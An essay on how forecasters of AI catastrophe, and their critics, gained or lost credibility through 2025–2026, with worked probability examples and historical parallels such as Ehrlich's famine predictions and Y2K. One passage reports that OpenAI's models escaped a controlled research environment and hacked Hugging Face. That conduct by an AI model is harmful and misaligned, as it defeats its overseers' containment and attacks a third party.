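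Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors who don't know how common eruptions are should also consider that life is more likely to last where eruptions are rare, so their own survival suggests a low rate. Over a long enough record, the two effects cancel out, and the frequency that survivors observe is a good guide to the real one.

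Thomas illustrates this with an imaginary Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts, so they should conclude the same thing, even though they could never have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas assumes that people should base their beliefs on the known chances, even when the outcome affects how many observers exist, and expects some philosophers to dispute this.

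Thomas's view is more convincing when applied to AI warnings. Suppose someone had given a 90% chance that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2025. If survival were not evidence against the forecast, that person would be just as credible in 2026, which is absurd. For a forecast of 10% within ten years, the dispute hardly matters, because after four years without a catastrophe it only affects whether an observer's confidence should be 49% or 50%.

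### The verdict on GPT-5

People made much larger judgments than these in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman had said it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the launch had technical bugs, and many users thought the model was a step backward in everyday use.

On August 9, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post. Sacks said the doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialized. He added that "this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen,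 who runs the blog, endorsed the post and found the replies unconvincing.

In the prediction Sacks describes, an AI has to be able to improve itself before it can take off. His own post suggests that models couldn't do this yet. He wrote that they needed heavy prompting, that someone had to check their output, and that they were "still at zero" in setting their own goals. The close competition between companies was evidence against the expectation that one of them would be far ahead by 2025, but weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do AI research by itself.

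Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz thought this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but wrong if it meant within years instead of decades. GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 and close to the existing trend, and a single disappointing release from one company couldn't rule out AGI by, say, 2032.

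In the same month, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a more precise response in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant that by August AI could complete eight-hour software tasks about half the time. That didn't happen. The length of task that AI could manage had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up but without the big jump. This was a good reason to lower the probability of AGI within two or three years, but it was no reason to think AGI would be safe.

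Others in the field responded in much the same way in interviews published that December with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. They still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous, but most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Daniel Kokotajlo called Sacks's and Krishnan's statements "deranged and/or dishonest".

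The firmness of these 20 people is poor evidence that the warnings were right. Anyone who had stopped believing in the danger would probably have left the field and not been on the list, and those who remained had careers and reputations tied to it. Their move to longer timelines is more informative, because it was a concession to their critics.

### What happened next

AI then improved faster than most people had predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, were also too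 slow.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. If warnings help bring about such precautions, years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence against the people who gave the warnings.

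Events like this can raise the standing of people who gave warnings, even in a year without a catastrophe. Suppose that before GPT-5, a forecaster who expected catastrophe gave a 30% chance that the new model would be a huge leap, while a skeptic gave 5%. When GPT-5 wasn't a huge leap, an observer who had been evenly split between them should have lowered their confidence in the forecaster from 50% to 42%. Suppose the forecaster had also given a 60% chance that an AI would escape its test environment and attack another company within a year, and the skeptic had given 20%. After the Hugging Face attack, the observer's confidence in the forecaster should have risen from 42% to 69%.

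The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an event counts in a forecaster's favor only if the forecaster predicted it beforehand and the skeptic thought it less likely. A skeptic who also expected AI agents to misbehave, but thought people would contain the damage, would lose no credibility. Yann LeCun was still unworried after the incidents, as was Jerry Kaplan, who discussed them in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Predicted signs that don't appear count too. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, acknowledged that measurable progress in 2025 was slower than in their scenario, at about 65% of its pace.

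Neither Sacks nor Krishnan seems to have withdrawn the 2025 verdict. Krishnan's departure from the White House became public in June 2026, as South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported. In August Sacks argued that a regulator would create long queues for new models and handicap the United States against China. In September he said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

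Sacks may still be right that the fears are overblown, since fast progress and a hacking incident don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Part of the 2025 post has also held up, because several companies were still competing closely a year later. But Krishnan's claim that events had disproved imminent AGI looks much weaker than it did. If one weak release counted against the warnings in 2025, the progress of 2026 should have counted in their favor.

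### "Not about imminence"

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". The critics were attacking the claim of imminence, which Russell says was never essential to that case.

Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with "short timelines" were those who thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. A 2016 post took 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% that such AI would arrive by 2036. People who argued this way wanted to start work early because research and international agreements could take decades. GPT-5 had no bearing on that argument, and Toner still thinks that AGI arriving at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on safety now.

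A speaker who says a warning was "not about imminence" is abandoning part of the original argument if it depended on a near date. Suppose a campaigner told lawmakers in 2023 that AGI was two years away and that they must halt AI training at once because there was no time for anything slower. In 2026 that campaigner can't say the date never mattered, since it was the reason for rejecting slower measures. The campaigner could still be right about the danger, but should admit the mistake about timing and explain why a halt is still the best policy.

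Listeners can check what a person said earlier, and whether the policy that person wants would still make sense if AGI were 30 years away. Funding research clearly would, but an emergency halt usually wouldn't. Holding Russell to a date that someone else gave is unfair, and using Russell's undated argument to excuse a campaigner who did give a date is just as misleading.

The same check is useful for people who deny that advanced AI is imminent. Gary Marcus wrote in the New York Times in 2025 that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, but according to Mowshowitz, he himself expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years. That would have counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT, and it is soon enough to matter for most of the policies Toner wants.

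A warning without a date loses no credibility in quiet years, but it gives a government little reason to act this year instead of next. Jeffrey Ladish, another of the 20 interviewees, responded to the slower progress of 2025 by saying, "Thank God we have more time." Admitting, as Ladish did, that the date had moved is a better answer to critics than saying it was never important.

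## What the authors of AI 2027 gained and lost by naming a year and revising it

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have repeatedly and publicly moved their dates for AGI, first later and then earlier, so their case tests whether audiences punish forecasters for changing an estimate.

*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and then improves itself until it far surpasses people by December. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors within weeks, by the authors' count. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, and the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he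 had expected.

### What the year meant

The title names the year that the authors thought most likely (the mode), or a year close to it. The median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that something will have happened, can be years later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

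When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, acknowledged this in the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. He said the team had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year, and because it would be annoying to change. Kokotajlo explained in a comment under *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 about two months before publication, when it was too late to rewrite everything.

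A footnote on the front page disclosed that the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, and in November 2025 they added a paragraph to the introduction saying so, but many people will have seen only the title.

The difference affects how much credibility the authors should lose if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027. Suppose an observer is evenly split between the forecaster in the example and someone who thought AGI by then was impossible. The observer's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 41%, or to 9% if the observer had read the title as a 90% prediction.

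### Two and a half years, reported as seven

AI 2027's authors moved their dates later during 2025. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found several faults in the model behind their timelines. In one of its curves, the length of task that AI could handle became infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting length, because each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 45). Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, which was one reason his median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

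In January 2026, after the authors had released a new forecasting model, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Other newspapers and magazines ran similar stories. Later that month, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed three kinds of error in them:

| Error | Outlets | Correction |
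|---|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror | 2027 was their likeliest year, and they had stressed their uncertainty |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's output at median settings | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror | Modes should be compared with modes, and medians with medians |
| Treating the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror | The website was using Lifland's settings, and Lifland expected AGI later |

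Together these errors made the delay look much longer than it was. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave a new date of about 2034 for superintelligence, which seems to come from Lifland's settings. That looks like a seven-year delay from 2027. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029.

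The authors accepted part of the blame for the confusion, because they hadn't reported their old medians or new modes prominently. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. Some articles were more careful than their headlines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

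In October 2026, Voss (2026) was still repeating the wrong figure in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, saying that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then the authors had moved their dates earlier twice.

### Back toward 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For each quantity, they compared the actual rate of change with the predicted rate. The best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and published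 the lower figure. Even at 65% of the pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July raising the estimate to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%. By August they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the big miss on SWE-bench Verified, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a change in what they counted.

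Their forecasts had already begun to move earlier in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster progress in coding. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
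| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. The large change came on November 10. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. That implies that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), five months ahead of the scenario.

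Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admitted that their model had been wrong. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4%. All the authors now thought AI would probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

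The press covered this revision differently from January's. In January, the headlines were about an expert changing his mind. In November, the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) also began with an expert's admission of error, but its main news was that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. 凤凰网 titled its article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), meaning that a former OpenAI researcher has changed his story, so at least one outlet presented a move to earlier dates as a reversal too. That article also explained that METR's 80% was a subjective guess. These articles are too few to show that the press is harder on people who move their dates later, and in November journalists could also write about METR's report, not just the authors.

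The authors don't seem to have lost their audience by naming a year and revising it. Axios previewed their next scenario, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and the group's newsletter has more than 29,000 subscribers. People who stopped listening are harder to count. One forum commenter urged the authors to rename the scenario because some unconvinced readers were dismissing it for its boldness.

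### The argument over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the title AI 2027 to damage the authors' credibility later. In the discussion of his own attack on Open Philanthropy's forecasts, he said the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought it brought short-term gains while hurting more cooperative people. He hadn't objected before because he didn't think objecting would make any difference.

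Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have made a mistake. Kokotajlo also recalled arguing for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like". But when he checked the survey the team had used to choose a name, he found that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second "Crunchtime 2027".

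Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended naming the year. He argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can admit they were wrong if AGI doesn't arrive. Another commenter thought a later year wouldn't have helped, because a scenario called "AI 2029" would also look bad if AI still seemed like a normal technology at the end of 2027. If AI no longer seemed normal by then, the commenter expected that nobody would hold the title against the authors.

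Habryka's argument would be stronger if 2027 had been the authors' median, but they thought AGI would probably arrive later. The title still gave people a date to check, unlike Yudkowsky's undated warnings. Lifland told AXRP that the title made people focus on the exact year more than the team had anticipated, but he thought many readers had moved in the right direction, toward believing that AGI could come quickly.

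### Why a change of mind can look like weakness

The economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole explained in a 1996 paper, *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, why people might exaggerate early in their careers and resist changing course later. In their model, a decision-maker receives new information over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Newcomers exaggerate because a bold estimate can signal ability, as it can for forecasters who know how skilled they are. Established people react too little to new evidence because someone whose early information was good shouldn't need to change much later, so a big change would suggest that their earlier judgment was poor.

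A simple version of the earlier forecasting model shows both effects. Suppose the shared expectation for the date of AGI has a standard deviation of ten years. Each year, forecasters receive a private signal whose error has a standard deviation of five years if they are able and ten if they are not. If they all report honestly, their estimates typically move by these amounts:

| Forecaster | First estimate's distance from the shared expectation | Size of the next revision |
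|---|---|---|
| Able | 8.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Less able | 7.1 years | 4.1 years |

A bold first estimate and a small revision both make a forecaster look skilled, so a forecaster who cares only about reputation has reason to exaggerate the first estimate and then revise it too little.

The launch of *AI 2027* partly fits the description of newcomers, because its authors were not yet widely known and the year in the title was earlier than their median forecasts. But Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025, so he didn't invent the date for publicity.

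The revisions fit the description of established people less well. By late 2025 the authors were famous for naming a year and had good reason to defend it, but they moved away from it. A year later they said their replacement model had been wrong too.

The authors may still have revised their forecasts too slowly. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't usually be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Since 2018, Kokotajlo's recorded dates have moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, a series of eleven would change direction two or fewer times only about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of underreaction, because several pieces of news in a row may have happened to point the same way, and the authors had to infer some of the oldest dates from other statements.

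Other commentators disagree about whether forecasters underreacted or overreacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many people should have made November's revisions months earlier, though he worried some were now going too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly. METR's measurements of the automation of AI research don't show how soon AI would match experts in every other field.

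### Whether a schedule helps

In April 2026 the authors said they tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. That could make revisions less damaging to their reputations. A new estimate looks like an admission of error if a forecaster publishes one only after a change of mind, but a quarterly estimate would appear anyway. Regular updates also give journalists a recent figure to compare with the new one, so they have less reason to compare it with the year in the 2025 story's title.

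The authors haven't kept to the schedule closely enough to test this. Their next updates came in August and November, and they rushed out the November one because they considered it urgent. Every update since the plan began has also moved the dates earlier, so nobody knows how the press would treat a routine move to later dates.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although its authors are urging companies and governments to do so. If they succeed and superhuman AI researchers don't arrive in 2027, critics will probably report another delay, even though the forecast didn't cover a slowdown.

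## What became of past doomsayers and their skeptics

Readers of *AI 2027* have had less than two years to reward or punish its forecasts. Some older predictions of disaster were made decades ago, long enough to trace the later careers of the people who made them and the people who scoffed.

### Paul Ehrlich and the famines

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife, Anne. It opened by claiming that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve to death. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, collects some of Ehrlich's other forecasts from the period. He thought India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. In a 1971 speech he said he would take "even money" that England would not exist in the year 2000.

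Famines in the 1970s and 1980s killed a few million people, not the hundreds of millions Paul Ehrlich had predicted. The main reason, according to Kovarik's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026), was the Green Revolution, a campaign that brought high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery to developing countries. India now feeds far more people than Ehrlich thought possible.

Ehrlich's forecasts were unusually easy to grade because he gave dates and sounded certain. He presented the famines as a certainty, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong should lose all credibility on that question. He gave only a 50% chance that England would not exist in 2000. When 2000 arrived, an observer who had been evenly split between Ehrlich and someone who thought England was safe should have lowered their confidence in Ehrlich from 50% to 33%.

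*The Population Bomb* made Paul Ehrlich famous long before anyone could check its predictions. According to Smithsonian Magazine, no major newspaper reviewed the book for four months, but Ehrlich promoted it relentlessly and it sold at least two million copies. He appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, then the most popular late-night program in the United States.

Ehrlich's error may have harmed other people. Dorling writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, published in *Nature*, that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that India sterilized more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Both governments had their own reasons for wanting fewer births, so nobody can say how much of this would have happened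 without Ehrlich. Dorling also credits the book with helping to make contraception available worldwide.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought population growth made people richer in the long run, because people invent ways around shortages. *Simon Says* (James, 2016) recounts that he later told Wired he had felt "utterly helpless" watching Ehrlich on *The Tonight Show*, because he couldn't counter an audience that size. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials he expected to become scarcer and bet on their prices.

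Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. Simon could win at most $1,000, but his possible loss had no limit.

All five prices fell, and the basket lost about 58% of its value. In October 1990 Simon received a check from Ehrlich for $576.07, with no note, as Kestenbaum (2014) reported for NPR.

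The bet was a poor test of what the two men disagreed about. It said nothing about famine. Metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels and speculation, and copper was unusually expensive in 1980 because of strikes in Chile and unrest in central Africa. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, worked out who would have won if the two had made the same bet in every year for which they had prices, from 1900 to 2008:

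| Length of bet | Periods in the data | Share Ehrlich would have won | Ehrlich's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 12.8% |
| 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 15.0% |

Of the 99 periods Kiel and colleagues examined, the decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and they concluded that Simon had been lucky. Those periods overlap heavily, though, so they contain only about ten decades' worth of separate evidence, and the result changes with the dates. McClintick and Emmett, whom they cite, found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, and also a single bet on the whole century. In a rerun of the bet described in Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again*, Simon wins for all but two of the starting years from 1980 to 1993, and Ehrlich wins for later starting years.

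The study weakens the case that the bet vindicated Simon, but it would also have weakened Ehrlich's case if he had won. Living standards rose enormously between 1900 and 2008, but Ehrlich would have won the bet in most ten-year periods, so prices can evidently rise even when the world is not running out of anything important. Suppose prices fall in 60% of decades if Simon's view is right, and in 40% if Ehrlich's is. An observer who first thought the two views equally likely should have been only 60% confident in Simon's after he won.

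Simon wanted to bet again. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him a wager on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, average temperatures, the number of species and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused because he thought these trends had too little to do with human welfare. James Salzman, a friend of Ehrlich's, argues in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that this shows why Ehrlich was ultimately right: clean air and a stable climate have no market price, so a bet on metals can't measure them. That is a sound objection to the first bet, but winning the second wouldn't have proved much either, because carbon dioxide was almost certain to rise whatever happened to human welfare.

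On the other side of environmental politics, the climate skeptic Hugh Ellsaesser also kept his opinion after losing a bet. He paid the climate scientist James Hansen $100 after 1990 set a temperature record, but said he thought Hansen had "lucked out". Donella Meadows compared this bet with Simon's, which was settled the same year.

### Why the loss cost Ehrlich so little among scientists

In 1990 Ehrlich also won a $345,000 MacArthur fellowship and shared Sweden's $240,000 Crafoord Prize with the biologist Edward O. Wilson. (The amounts are from Jacoby's *Riches rain on Doctor Doom*, a column hostile to Ehrlich.) If he and Wilson split the Crafoord money equally, Ehrlich's prizes that year came to about 800 times what he paid Simon.

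The MacArthur judges can't have been reacting to the lost bet, because they announced the fellowship in August and the check settling the bet arrived in October. But they knew the famines hadn't come, and more honors followed after the bet became public, including the Heinz Award in 1995, the Tyler Prize in 1998 and the Blue Planet Prize in 1999.

Part of the explanation is that scientists were judging Ehrlich on other work, which didn't depend on whether India could feed itself. He won the Crafoord Prize for his research on how scattered populations of butterflies survive. In 1964 he and the botanist Peter Raven had also introduced the idea of co-evolution, in which species such as caterpillars and the plants they eat shape each other's evolution.

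The judges also gave Ehrlich credit for his warnings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Crafoord Prize 1990* praises his influence on public awareness of environmental catastrophe, and the MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* (1990) begins by calling him a pioneer in alerting the public to overpopulation. Many scientists shared his general view, even if they wouldn't have put a date on it. Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the Green Revolution, said in his Nobel lecture that its success was only temporary. In a remark quoted by Hektoen International (2026), Ehrlich pointed out that 58 academies of science had called population growth a major problem in 1994. Biologists who wanted to punish him for the general view would have had to criticize their own academies. An AI researcher whose high estimate is close to what colleagues expect is in the same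 position.

Ehrlich also received honors from people who already agreed with him. International Policy Digest's *When Doomsayers Turn Out to be Wrong* repeats one critic's count that perhaps half of his 18 listed awards came from environmental groups. He had been a full professor since 1966, two years before the book, so his salary never depended on it. John Holdren, who helped choose the metals for Ehrlich's losing bet, later became President Obama's science adviser.

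Outside science, Ehrlich became the standard example of a false prophet. When *60 Minutes* interviewed him respectfully in January 2023, viewers mocked him on Twitter. According to Fox News' *Twitter eviscerates doomsday biologist who claims he’s been mostly right*, he replied that if he was always wrong "so is science", since he had won virtually every scientific honor. He told Salzman that he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets bring prices down, but he never gave up the main claim, and in 2009 he called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic".

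Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, aged 93, and his obituaries split along the same lines. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* listed his prizes and quoted colleagues on his courage. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* ended, "And now Ehrlich is dead. Good for him." The New York Times called his predictions "premature", which Goldberg took as proof that elites had never abandoned them. In November, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a visionary and gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph. Demsas attacked the tribute two weeks later.

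Some of the hostility toward Ehrlich is about forced sterilization rather than bad forecasting. Demsas and the Washington Examiner are at least as angry about it as about the famines that didn't come, and they would probably dislike him even if his forecasts had been better. Not all scientists forgave him either. Dorling's obituary in *Nature* says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population "has not proved to be justified".

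Simon's rewards were nearly the opposite of Ehrlich's. Fortune listed him among 150 great minds of the 1990s, and Wired named him the "Doomslayer". But in his autobiography he described himself as a professional outcast who had never received a standard mark of respect from his academic fields. He was exaggerating, since he had published in several of the best economics journals. Still, the economics department at the University of Maryland turned him down twice, and he joined the business school instead. He died in 1998, three years before a free-market think tank began giving an annual award in his name.

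Simon was right about metals, but he wasn't reliable on everything. The University of Illinois, where he taught before Maryland, describes him as a climate change denier. His admirers have overlooked that as readily as Ehrlich's have overlooked his mistaken predictions of famine.

### What *The Limits to Growth* said

Donella Meadows, who compared the two bets, had helped write an even better-known warning, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It reported on a computer model of the world that she built at MIT with Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and others for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. The model tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources, and how each affected the others.

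The book concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that population and industry would then probably fall suddenly. It presented several scenarios instead of one forecast. In the "standard run", dwindling resources cause industry to collapse in the first half of the twenty-first century, and population then falls. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. In other scenarios, people limit births and consumption early enough to avoid collapse.

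Many people believe that the book predicted oil would run out by 1992. This comes from a table showing how long known reserves would last. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, it will last

ln(rs + 1) / r years.

Known oil reserves in the early 1970s would have lasted 31 years at constant use. Use was growing by 3.9% a year, which cuts that to 20. The table also gave figures for reserves five times as large, because the team knew that companies would find more:

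| Resource | Years left, constant use | Years left, growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |

Critics treated the third column as the prediction and ignored the fourth. The fourth would also have been a poor forecast, since it has oil running out around 2022. People found more oil than it assumed, and their use of oil grew more slowly. But its arithmetic is correct, and it illustrated how quickly growth uses up even a much larger supply.

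Critics ridiculed the book almost at once. In April 1972, three reviewers in the New York Times called it "empty and misleading" and said its model amounted to garbage in, garbage out. In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus published a more careful attack on the model's predecessor, designed by the engineer Jay Forrester. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had used hardly any real data and had left out how rising prices encourage people to find substitutes.

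Later comparisons with data were more favorable to *The Limits to Growth*. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found that data from 1970 to 2000 closely matched the standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found the best match with two other scenarios, one with more resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth stops fairly soon in both, but only one ends in collapse.

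A good match so far is weak evidence for a collapse later, because most of the scenarios rise together for decades before they separate. An older prediction failed after fitting the earlier data well. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that fitted two thousand years of population estimates and reached infinity on November 13, 2026, a date that DeGeurin (2026) revisited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The formula gave 3.6 billion people for 1975, and the actual population was even higher, at about 4.1 billion, but then birth rates fell. When the predicted date passed three weeks ago, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

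Neither side's career suffered from the dispute over *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the book, won a MacArthur fellowship in 1994, and her co-author Dennis Meadows won the Japan Prize, a major science award, in 2009. William Nordhaus, who criticized the book, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on climate change. Almost nobody outside the field remembers the book's scenarios in which things turned out well, so its public reputation rests largely on a claim about oil that it didn't make.

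### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Luu expected Ehrlich to claim that his warnings had helped prevent the famines, but found him insisting that disaster was still coming. People who warned about the Y2K computer bug have a much better claim to have prevented something. Their case is the standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which a warning leads people to prevent a harm and then looks mistaken because the harm did not come.

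Early programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, warned in "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade paper Computerworld, that companies had barely begun to deal with the problem. The software expert Edward Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer went further in their bestseller, *Time Bomb 2000*, telling families how to prepare for disruptions lasting from a few days to several years.

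Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on Y2K repairs worldwide, about $100 billion of it in the United States. The failures that followed were scattered and mostly small. The US military lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours. Monitoring equipment failed at a few Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. The most serious known harm was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and staff didn't find the error until May. As a result, 154 women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

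By then many people had decided that the Y2K problem was a hoax. Their best evidence was that Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent little, yet had little more trouble than the United States or Britain. Many American schools and small businesses had also done almost nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organizations could safely have waited and fixed whatever broke.

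Engineers who did the repairs disagree. Martyn Thomas, who led much of this work for the accounting firm Deloitte, says they found and corrected faults that would have stopped important systems. He and others point out that countries such as Italy relied less on old custom-built software and bought programs and equipment from American companies that had already fixed them, so these countries had a calm New Year partly because others had paid for repairs.

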